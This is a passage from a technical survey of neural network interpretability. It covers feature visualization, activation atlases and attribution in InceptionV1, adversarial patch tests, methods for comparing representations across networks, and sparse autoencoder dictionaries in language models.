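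The researchers also prove that knowing which input produces the highest activation is not enough to predict the activation for other inputs. For example, one function might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, while another stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rises to 1. Both peak at the same input but differ almost everywhere in between. Visualizations therefore cannot guarantee a correct prediction without strong assumptions about the network, though the proof does not establish how often they mislead people in practice.

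An atlas is partly protected from these problems because its targets are averages of activations that photographs produced. But its images come from the same kind of search, which only requires a match at the chosen layer. A researcher could apply the test from Geirhos and colleagues by running each finished image through the network and comparing its activations in earlier layers with those of the photographs in the cell. If the activations differ greatly, the image may still be a useful label for the cell, but it is poor evidence of what the network detected in the photographs.

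Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always showing them with real examples. They do not consider real examples fully safe either, because others have shown that someone with access to the network can manipulate them too.

### Newer ways of making the images

Much of the difficulty is deciding which images the search may consider. It finds noise if there are too few restrictions, but adding too many may make the picture reflect the restrictions more than the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that restrictions designed by hand may introduce outside biases. An image generator can make the results look realistic, but it is then hard to tell whether a detail comes from the generator or the network under study.

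*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACO, a method that uses a simpler restriction. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). In newer networks, the usual search produces images whose fine waves are far stronger than those in photographs. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which matter more for recognising objects.

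Fel and colleagues made images for 500 classes and tested whether six other classifiers could recognise them. For images made from FlexiViT, a modern network, the other classifiers recognised the intended class in 64% to 96% of cases with MACO and 25% to 61% with the older method. Recognition by other networks is useful evidence that the images contain features of the class, but it does not show that the images reveal what is peculiar to FlexiViT.

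Fel and colleagues also ran the test with covered photographs on 174 people, using units from the output layers of three networks. Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw the older images. The group that saw the older images did not differ significantly from the group that saw none. This result applies to output classes such as "white shark", and hidden layers may be harder. They add that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an image that shows this pattern may have to depart from the usual magnitudes.

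*VITAL* (2025) introduces another new method and tests it with 58 people, who rated how well images matched a word or a set of photographs and described some images in their own words. The study reports a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher for its own images. Asking for descriptions is a demanding test because participants have no answers to choose from.

In their main study, Colin and colleagues showed participants a MACO image for each feature of six vision models, along with nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words, so this study also avoided multiple choice. After quality checks, it had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

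On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicks ranged from 71 for the model DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, a model trained on labelled photographs. People can therefore learn a good deal from these displays. But participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, even though their descriptions agreed least for that model. Feeling that a picture is clear is therefore weak evidence of understanding it. Every participant also saw the photographs, so the study does not show how much the MACO images contributed.

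### Choosing example passages for text

Feature visualization is harder to apply to language models because text consists of separate tokens, which cannot change by small amounts as pixels can. Researchers instead show passages from the sample, with the relevant token marked, or give the passages to a language model and ask it to describe what they have in common.

The passages are a second sample, drawn from the first. Researchers often show the ones with the strongest activations, which can make a direction seem much narrower than it is. Suppose 10,000 passages activate some direction. The strongest 100 are about legal contracts, the next 900 are about other formal agreements, and the remaining 9,000 are about promises of any kind. The ten strongest passages would all be about contracts, so a reader or a language model would probably label the direction "contract law", which fits only 1%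 of the passages.

Ten passages drawn at random from all 10,000 would include about nine everyday promises, and there is a 90% chance that none would be about contracts. The label would probably be "promises", which is more accurate but omits that contracts activate the direction most strongly. A third option is to divide the range of activation into ten bands and take one passage from each. This shows how the meaning changes with activation strength, but the selection no longer reflects how often each kind of passage occurs.

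Passages with weak activations may be unrelated to the concept, given the overlap that Goldberg and colleagues found. A language model asked to find their common theme may respond with something vague, such as "general statements". Using examples from the whole range therefore gives a broader description that may be too vague, while using only strong examples gives a clear one that may be too narrow. Showing the two descriptions separately lets a reader see whether they agree.

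The same choice arises for a cluster, with closeness to the cluster's average taking the place of activation strength. Suppose a cluster has 90 passages in which "in" refers to time and 10 in which it refers to place. In the ten passages nearest the average, "in" would probably always refer to time, while ten passages chosen at random would have a 67% chance of including at least one in which it refers to place.

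To test a description, a researcher can give it to a person or another language model and ask which new passages will activate the direction. The choice of test passages matters as much as the choice of examples. If the test compares the strongest passages with ones that do not activate the direction at all, "contract law" gets a perfect score. If it uses passages from the whole range of activations, the same description misses 99% of the active ones. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with less extreme ones in a 2023 study, people's accuracy also fell sharply.

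Drawing the test passages from more than one collection also helps, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Passages from a single collection can miss a meaning that appears only in another, even if they cover the whole range of activation.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A more recent approach is to train a language model, called the decoder, to read activation vectors directly. The user asks a question such as "What is this model's conversational style?", and the decoder answers in words. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes the earlier work on language models, LatentQA, and a later version, Activation Oracles.

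The question comes with several placeholder tokens. As the decoder processes them, the program adds an activation vector h from the model under study to the decoder's own vector w at each placeholder. Activation Oracles first rescale h to the length of w:

w′ = w + (|w| / |h|) × h

The decoder learns from many examples of activations, questions and correct answers. The formula keeps only the direction of h, so two activation vectors that point the same way but have lengths of 4 and 10 produce the same answer. The decoder may be able to name a concept, but it cannot use the vector's length to estimate how strongly the model responded.

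Yamamoto and colleagues built a decoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes an image by removing noise in 28 steps. The decoder reads the generator's activations partway through these steps and answers questions about the final image. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. Some questions were about details in the user's prompt, and others were about details the generator had added, such as the letter's colour when the prompt was "capital letter a".

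The test used 6,000 questions about 1,000 new images, and another language model judged the answers. At steps 6, 13 and 21, the decoder was more accurate than a larger model given the unfinished image from the same step. The gap was especially large at step 6, when many details were still blurred. The decoder's accuracy was low when it received no activations or those of a different image, so its answers did not depend on the question alone.

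Even with these controls, the decoder might infer an answer from related information in the activations rather than read it directly. For example, if the activations indicate a forest, the decoder might answer that an object is green because things in forests often are, even if the activations do not yet contain the object's colour. This answer would still depend on the activations and would often be right.

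A steering experiment gives some evidence that the decoder responds to features the generator uses. Yamamoto and colleagues adjusted the generator until the decoder assigned a higher probability to a chosen answer, then checked whether the finished images had the desired attribute. The table gives the average success rate over eight attributes for three limits on how much the image could change.

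| Method | Small change (0.3) | Medium change (0.4) | Large change (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder that reads activations | 41% | 68% | 81% |
| Concept Sliders, an existing steering method | 17% | 57% | 76% |
| Model that looks at the unfinished image | 16% | 27% | 31% |

The decoder outperformed Concept Sliders by a large margin when the image could change only a little, but by a small margin when it could change more. Almost a fifth of the attempts failed even at the highest limit on change.

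Between steps 6 and 21, the decoder's accuracy improved little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, and much more for textures, clothing, hair and colours. The generator probably fixes the layout first and the details later. But a wrong answer at step 6 could mean either that the activations do not yet contain the detail or that the decoder has not learned to find it, so errors alone are not enough to determine when the generator fixes a detail.

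A decoder's label for a cell of an atlas may be unreliable if it is based on the cell's average vector. These decoders are trained on activations that a model produced, and an average of different patterns may not resemble any of them. The decoder would still give a fluent answer, with no sign that the vector was unfamiliar. It is safer to ask the decoder the same question about individual vectors from the cell and count how many answers agree.

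## What the maps showed, and how it was tested

Once each cell has an image, a reader can compare parts of a layer and follow a concept from one layer to the next. The atlases of InceptionV1 gave a plausible account of how the network builds its classes. They also contained a few images that seemed out of place, and Carter and colleagues used these to make predictions they could test on photographs.

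### From textures to objects

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares an early, a middle and a late layer. In the early layer, mixed3b, the images mostly show textures and simple patterns. In the middle layer, mixed4c, many show parts and surroundings that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water. In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, the images closely resemble the classes themselves. Carter's shorter account for Google follows "cabbage" through these layers. The images for cabbage are unspecific in mixed3b, look like the leaves of any plant in mixed4c, and show leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b.

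The overall arrangement also changes. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and other food between them, and in mixed4c the groups form narrow "peninsulas". UMAP may be responsible for much of the peninsula shape, so the separation of people from animals is the more meaningful finding.

Concepts also seem to combine. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate images, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single image contains both. Carter and colleagues see this as a new concept formed from the two earlier ones. This is plausible, particularly since later layers respond to larger areas of the input, which can include both sand and water. But averaging could produce the same image if a cell held some vectors for sand and others for water. Checking the individual vectors would settle this, because in a true combination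 most of them would be similar to both.

The images could also come from the method rather than from anything the network learned. To check this, Gilboa and Gur-Ari made an atlas of an untrained network. UMAP found no clusters and the images were not interpretable, although inputs of similar colour tended to lie near each other. Their network was much smaller than InceptionV1, but the result suggests that recognisable images depend on training.

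### Attribution

Many cells carry the name of a class as well as an image. These labels come from attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector raised or lowered a class score. For a vector h and a class c, Carter and colleagues compute

attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The logit is the network's score for the class before the scores are converted into probabilities. The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c lists how fast that score changes as each neuron's value increases. If two neurons have values of 2 and 3 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), the attribution is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

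This is a linear approximation, because it assumes that each neuron has the same effect at every value. The assumption holds at mixed5b, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It can fail in earlier layers. Suppose the score for "fireboat" rises by 1 as a water neuron goes from 0 to 1, then stays level at higher values. When the neuron is at 3, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is also 0, even though setting the neuron to 0 would lower the score by 1.

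Another problem is that max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small area, so the gradient is zero for all the others. If two neighbouring positions have values of 5.0 and 4.9, the second gets no attribution, and a tiny change in the photograph could reverse the result. Carter and colleagues reduced this noise by using a smoother version of max pooling when they computed the gradient.

The gradient depends on the rest of the photograph, so the same vector can have different attributions in different places. A cell's label comes from the average attribution of all its vectors. In early layers these averages are small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture may support a class in one photograph and count against it in another.

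A label names a class that the activation supports, which may not be what the image shows. In mixed4c, images of plain water have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion". Images of people have labels for things they use or wear, such as "flute" and "bow tie".

Attribution can also highlight the parts of an atlas that matter for one class. For "fireboat", the highlighted areas of mixed4d show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Water supports "fireboat" and buildings support "streetcar", so the surroundings help to distinguish the two classes at this layer. Carter and colleagues say they picked these examples for brevity, so it is unclear how many classes can be distinguished this clearly.

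### Maps of a single class

A class map goes further and keeps only the vectors that support the chosen class, arranging them in a new layout. Because of this selection, the space a concept takes up no longer reflects how often it occurs in the full sample.

Carter and colleagues describe two ways of choosing the vectors. The first keeps a vector if it supports the class more than any other, even if only weakly. The second keeps a vector if its attribution to the class is large, even if it supports another class more. The table applies both rules to three vectors with made-up attributions, counting anything above 1 as large.

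| Vector | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept if "snorkel" is highest | Kept if attribution is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tube | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Plain blue water | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Fish | 2.0 | 4.0 | No | Yes |

Selecting the activation vectors whose strongest class is "snorkeller" leaves out fish, even though fish are good evidence for a snorkeller, and includes backgrounds that are only weak evidence. Selecting vectors with a large attribution to that class includes the fish but leaves out the water, which may still matter if it fills most of the photograph.

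The choice is especially important when comparing classes. Apart from ties, each vector has only one strongest class, so two maps made by that rule would share no vectors, and even very similar classes would look completely different. With a million vectors and 1,000 classes, each map would also have only about 1,000 vectors on average. Carter and colleagues compared classes using large attributions, which lets both classes keep the features they share.

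Both rules leave out evidence against a class, and both can miss a vector whose attribution is too low because of the linear approximation.

Some class maps contain surroundings as well as objects. In Carter's Google write-up, the map for "ibex" shows rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur, and the map for "red fox" includes woods and snow. This suggests that the network uses the setting to recognise the animal, which is reasonable for photographs like those in its training data but might fail for a fox indoors.

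### The baseball and the shark

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues placed the vectors for both on one map. A vector's horizontal position shows the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE sets its vertical position. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like a baseball. The researchers suspected the network used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

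They tested this by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one to "baseball". Another map suggested that the network recognised a scuba diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives. Pasting a similar object into a snorkelling photograph produced much the same pattern.

The researchers also pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to make the network classify it as a "wok", but the effect was weaker. This too was predictable from the map, because the noodle images were nearer its centre, where the difference in attribution is smaller. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. If so, the network learned a real association in its data rather than confusing two things that look alike.

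The researchers then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. Each set included one patch from the examples above. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph. As a control, they compared each patch with a patch of random noise to make sure that it was not just covering up the original object.

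The higher rate counts the best result from several attempts, so it is a weaker guide to how a typical patch performs. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would work in 87% of photographs. The actual rate rose only slightly, so success probably depends mainly on the photograph and the patch, and little on position.

The noise control shows that the content of the patch matters, but noise differs from a baseball in many ways. A better test would also use ordinary objects that the map did not pick out, such as a tennis racket or a loaf of bread. To test the explanation as well as the prediction, one could remove the suspected detector from the network and check whether the baseball still had the same effect.

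Still, the result is good evidence that class maps can reveal weaknesses that people would be unlikely to guess. Carter and colleagues did not know to look for these patches until they saw the maps. The test does not show how often this works. The researchers say that some comparisons revealed no such patches and that some images on the maps had no effect when pasted. They tested only InceptionV1 and do not give a success rate for all the comparisons they tried, so the rate of 2 in 5 applies only to a few chosen patches.

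### Searching for patches automatically

Later experiments give a better idea of how unusual the chosen pairs were. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted small natural pictures of randomly chosen classes into photographs of other classes. The network gave the pasted class an average probability of only about 0.2%. An ordinary patch showing the intended class therefore has almost no effect when the two classes are unrelated.

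Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the hand-picked comparisons with a search. For each pair of classes, they used an image generator to make ten patches that changed the network's answer. They then compared the activations from these patches with those from about 265,000 natural images and kept the 300 most similar images, excluding any for which the network ranked the intended class among its top ten answers. Finally, they pasted the 300 into 50 photographs and selected the ten that worked best.

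The search found working patches for all nine examples the researchers knew of from earlier work on ImageNet, including three from Carter and colleagues. The original patches were therefore not isolated accidents.

The researchers then ran the search on 5,000 pairs, combining each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% changed the answer in at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the intended class. Some photographs already had the wrong label without a patch, so the researchers subtracted these cases from the success rates.

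The comparison patches unsurprisingly did better, since they could show the intended class while the search had to find something else. But their success also means that similar classes are easy to confuse, even without knowing the network's particular weaknesses. Whales and sharks are both large grey animals in water, so the baseball may have worked partly because it is easy to change the network's answer from one to the other.

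The search rarely worked for unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make clothing look like traffic-related objects for 100 pairs of classes, and only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded in at least half of the photographs. An atlas reader who wants to find weaknesses should therefore start with classes the network already tends to confuse.

### Narrow and wide networks

An atlas can also suggest differences between networks that don't show up in their accuracy. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks with different numbers of neurons in the layer just before the output, then made a 15 × 15 atlas of that layer for each network.

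| Images | Narrow network | Wide network | Extra structure in the wide network's atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 neurons, 99.0% accurate | 2,048 neurons, 99.0% accurate | 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar |
| MNIST digits shifted sideways | 20 neurons, 96.0% accurate | 2,048 neurons, 96.8% accurate | How far each digit was shifted |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64 neurons, 83% accurate | 2,048 neurons, 82% accurate | Colour of cars and direction that horses face |

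For CIFAR-10, the earlier layers were wider too. With the shifted digits, the wide network's vectors formed a ring for each digit. The position around the ring corresponded to the size of the shift, a detail that wasn't needed to name the digit. A ring is the natural shape because pixels shifted off one side of the image came back on at the other, so 28 steps returned the digit to its starting point.

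The original pixels contain the same details, so the wide network might just be passing them through. Gilboa and Gur-Ari therefore made an atlas from the raw MNIST images. The digits formed less distinct groups and the finer styles were not visible, which suggests the network had made this structure clearer.

The researchers made these comparisons by eye, so they then tested whether the extra information was useful. They trained networks on one task, froze every layer except the last, and retrained the last layer on a new task. If a frozen layer has kept information that the original task did not need, the new task should be easier.

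In one experiment, networks were trained to tell how far a digit had been shifted, then retrained to name the digit. Width made little difference to accuracy on the original task, but wider networks were much more accurate on the new one. Accuracy on the new task rose quickly up to 784 neurons, the number of pixels in the image, and more slowly after that. Some of the early increase may come from the narrow layers being too small to hold the whole image. At 784 neurons, the retrained networks did about as well as a simple classifier working directly from the pixels. Only networks wider than that did better, which is the evidence that they had learned something useful for the new task.

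But the researchers also gave the narrow networks more layers, to keep the total number of weights about the same. The widest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons and the narrowest had 20 layers of 250, so the narrow networks could discard information about the digit at many more points.

In a second experiment, networks first learned to sort photographs into aquatic mammals, fish and flowers, and then had to distinguish types within each group, such as dolphins and seals. Wider networks again did better than narrower ones on the new task and about equally well on the old one. But a wider layer also gives the new classifier more weights to adjust, which might help even if the features were no better. Training only the last layer of otherwise untrained networks of the same widths would show how much the extra weights help.

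The tests support the idea that a wide layer keeps more information than its original task requires. They do not confirm particular clusters in the atlases, partly because the networks in the shifted-digit test had a different design from the networks that were mapped.

### Why two atlases are hard to compare

Gilboa and Gur-Ari could learn from separate maps because they were only asking whether a kind of structure was present. Matching one map to another in detail is much harder. Carter and colleagues write that atlases of two slightly different models show very little about how the models differ. Even for two layers of the same network, similar features appear in unrelated places.

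One reason is that the order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged but swaps two entries in every activation vector. Two separately trained networks may order their neurons differently and also spread the same information over different combinations of neurons. The maps' layouts can differ too, because rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change which vectors are neighbours, and different starting positions can rearrange the clusters.

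Different networks can also produce summaries that look the same. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognise the digits 3, 5 and 8, and compared the version after one round of training (94% accurate) with the version after five (98% accurate). They used a standard method to find three concepts in each version, and illustrated each concept with the images that matched it most strongly. The two sets of images were practically indistinguishable. The versions differed on ambiguous digits, which matched the concepts less strongly and so did not appear among the examples.

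The solution is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare how each network relates them. Kondapaneni and colleagues first list every other image in order of its distance from a given image, separately for each network. If D_A is an image's place in the list for network A and D_B is its place for network B, the difference is

G = tanh(γ × (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B))

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. An image that ranks 500th in A and 600th in B has a fraction of −100/500 = −0.2, while one that ranks 1st in A and 101st in B has a fraction of −100/1 = −100. The tanh function keeps G between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches these limits. The method then groups images that are close in A but far apart in B. For the digits, it found groups that the weaker version represented as similar and the stronger one did not.

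### Matching positions and rotating one space onto another

Even with the same inputs, two networks are hard to compare directly if they divide those inputs differently. For example, one language model may treat "unhappy" as a single token while another splits it in two. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models, then averages each neuron's activations over the tokens in each stretch. For image models with grids of different sizes, it resamples the activations onto a common grid.

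In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) keep one vector per sentence, made up of each neuron's highest value over the tokens, so they don't have to match positions. Their "atlas" is a sparse autoencoder's dictionary rather than a map, and has about 16,000 directions for Gemma 2 2B, each with a written label. They aim to use these labels for other language models without training and labelling a new dictionary.

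They put the vectors for the same sentences into two tables, A_s for the new model and A_c for the dictionary, and look for a matrix T that converts one into the other:

minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. When both spaces have the same number of dimensions, the condition allows T to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. For example, three inputs might have vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in one network and (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) in another. A quarter turn converts the first set exactly into the second. The same turn predicts that an input at (2, 1) in the first network will be at (−1, 2) in the second.

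Puri and colleagues tested the method on 454 neurons, all from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose meanings were already fairly clear. They described each neuron's concept in terms of the Gemma dictionary, converted the description with T, and checked how highly the correct neuron ranked. The table gives the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the correct neuron always comes first. Random rankings would score 0.015.

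| Sentences used to find T | Orthogonal Procrustes | Ordinary linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

More data usually helps a regression, so this one's collapse is surprising. Perhaps an unrestricted matrix can reproduce the activations accurately by stretching the space in ways that distort the meaning of individual neurons. Whatever the cause, the result shows that shared inputs alone do not guarantee a useful comparison.

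The near-perfect score for Procrustes applies to choosing among 454 neurons that the researchers had selected for their clear descriptions. In a harder test, they converted 100 random directions from the dictionary and checked whether each one ranked the same sentences highly in the new model. The conversion preserves much of the meaning but also loses a good deal. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 in the main results, compared with 0.046 for random rankings.

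Puri and colleagues also added converted directions to Llama's activations while it generated text. When added at five layers at once, at the best strength for each concept, the directions closed an average of 85% of the gap between the usual share of texts about the concept and 100%. Random directions closed less than 2%. The converted directions therefore affect what the model writes, although the score does not measure whether the text is still fluent.

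Part of the difficulty may come from comparing neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that pretrained vision models look more alike when researchers compare directions from sparse autoencoders instead of raw activations. The paper attributes this to each network distributing its features over its neurons differently. However, the researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair of models jointly to use a shared set of features, which may account for some of the similarity.

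### Drawing two graphs together

Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *TopoAlign*, make visual comparison possible by drawing two mapper graphs at the same time. Both graphs group the same inputs, so the program can measure how many inputs a node in one graph shares with a node in the other. It then chooses positions p for all the nodes by minimising

L = L₁ + L₂ + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

L₁ and L₂ keep each graph readable, and the last term pulls together nodes i and j from different graphs if they share inputs. The weight wᵢⱼ is their Jaccard index. With λ = 0, the program draws the graphs independently and matching regions end up in unrelated places, but a larger λ puts them in similar positions in the side-by-side view.

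Yan and colleagues used this method on BERT after training it to sort 4,872 words, mainly prepositions, into categories such as time and location. At layer 3, each group mostly contained uses of the same word, whatever their meaning. At layer 12, the groups followed the categories, much as the last layer of InceptionV1 is close to its classes. The layer 12 result is expected, since the researchers had trained BERT on these categories.

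The researchers also compared BERT with a much smaller version called BERT-Tiny. One group of examples contained the word "like" in three categories, which BERT separated and BERT-Tiny did not. BERT classified all of these examples correctly, compared with 58% for BERT-Tiny. The visible difference between the graphs therefore accompanied a difference in performance, although the researchers chose this group because BERT-Tiny performed worst on it.

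Matching positions can make two graphs look more alike than they are, since a large λ pulls their nodes together by design. The number of shared inputs is a more reliable measure of their similarity. In a study with five machine-learning researchers, all five found the joint layout useful, but one initially thought the distance between nodes showed how similar the clusters were.

A difference between two networks may also have no effect on their answers. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents an earlier method that includes a test for this. The method describes one network's activations as a mixture of concepts and predicts the strength of each concept from the other network's activations. It then replaces one concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, runs the rest of the first network, and counts how many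 answers change. As a baseline, it does the same with strengths predicted from the first network's own activations, since even these predictions are imperfect. If the other network's predictions change more answers than the baseline, the other network lacks some information about the concept that the first network uses.

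## Feature directions learned from the sample

An activation atlas shows which combinations of neurons are common, but not the parts that make them up. Carter and colleagues suspected that matrix factorisation might help, but did not yet know how to apply it. This method rewrites each vector in a large table as a mixture of shared directions.

Suppose a layer has one direction each for fur, eyes and grass, and a patch of a photograph can contain any of them. There are seven non-empty mixtures: each feature alone, the three pairs, and all three together. An atlas shows these as seven places, without showing that four of them involve fur. With 20 features there would be 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 mixtures, more than the number of vectors in a typical sample. If no photograph in the sample has eyes and grass without fur, the atlas has no place for that mixture, but a list of the three directions can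 still describe it as the sum of two entries. However, the list does not show which of the seven mixtures are common.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of this kind, called a dictionary, from a sample of activation vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized language model. Their team included two of the atlas's creators, Shan Carter and Chris Olah. For each activation vector x, the calculation has three steps:

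1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a strength, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the strengths: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ to lower the average loss over the sample. The penalty, which is the sparsity rule, pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the k highest strengths for each vector.

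The sample determines which directions are worth learning. If fur is the direction (1, 0) and eyes the direction (0, 1), a dictionary could have a separate entry for each or a single entry for both along (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the lowest possible loss when λ = 1.

| Activation vector | Two separate entries | One combined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and eyes together, (3, 4) | 6.50 | 4.75 |
| Fur alone, (3, 0) | 2.75 | 7.31 |
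| Eyes alone, (0, 4) | 3.75 | 8.71 |

If fur and eyes nearly always appear together in the sample, a single entry for both gives a lower loss and leaves room in the dictionary for another concept. The two concepts get separate entries only if they appear apart often enough.

Researchers treat each direction as a feature and infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it strongly. This assumes that the network represents concepts as directions and combines them by addition, and that it can fit more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

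Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the vectors rebuilt from them explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. A description based on these features may therefore miss up to 35% of the variation.

Researchers can also use the directions to test new combinations. One entry was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it to five times its maximum while the model read code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3. Another entry was active on mistakes in code, and raising it on correct code produced an error message. These are selected examples, but they show that some entries keep their effect outside their usual combinations. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge, although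 the sample contained only text.

### How common a concept has to be

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training favours the directions that lower the average loss most. Suppose a feature occurs with strength a in a fraction p of the vectors and is unrelated to the other features. Giving it an entry lowers the average loss by

p × (a − λ/2)²

With λ = 1 and a = 5, this is 20.25p. A feature a hundred times rarer would need to be about nine times as strong to reach the same value. The dictionary can therefore lack an entry for a rare concept even when the sample contains it.

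Templeton and colleagues measured this relationship in 2024 with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. To check whether a concept had its own entry, they ran its name through the model and took the five most active entries. A language model described each entry, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the sample, which overcounts concepts whose names have other meanings, such as "lead".

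In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries, so its threshold was slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

An entry counts as live if it was active at least once in a test on 10 million tokens, and as dead otherwise. The share of dead entries rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which had 32 times as many entries but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead entries may have been rarely active rather than useless. An entry for something that occurs at a rate of 1 in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never being active in such a test.

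The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. The rebuilt vectors can still contain information about a concept that has no entry, because several broader entries can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The sample closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so the study could not establish whether the threshold for having an entry arose because the sample contained too few examples of rare concepts or because the model had learned them poorly.

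Later work gives mixed evidence that concepts more common in the sample are more likely to get dictionary entries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no suitable entry for birds with purple underparts, which very few of its photographs show. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the five languages listed as making up the sample, 74% of which was English, had fewer language-specific entries than other languages. This may be because a dictionary describes text in common languages mainly by topic and grammar, while for text in an uncommon language, the most useful thing to represent is the language itself.

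### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a mathematical explanation for the role of frequency. They assume that every vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that no two features always occur together. If a dictionary with m entries is close to the best possible for its size, it is certain to recover feature i when

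pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the feature's frequency, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features after the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, and √m is only 362 when m = 131,072. Simulations recovered a much larger share of the features. The result for such power laws also requires frequency to fall faster than 1/rank, which excludes Zipf's law, where frequency is proportional to 1/rank. Templeton and colleagues suggested that Zipf's law might explain their threshold.

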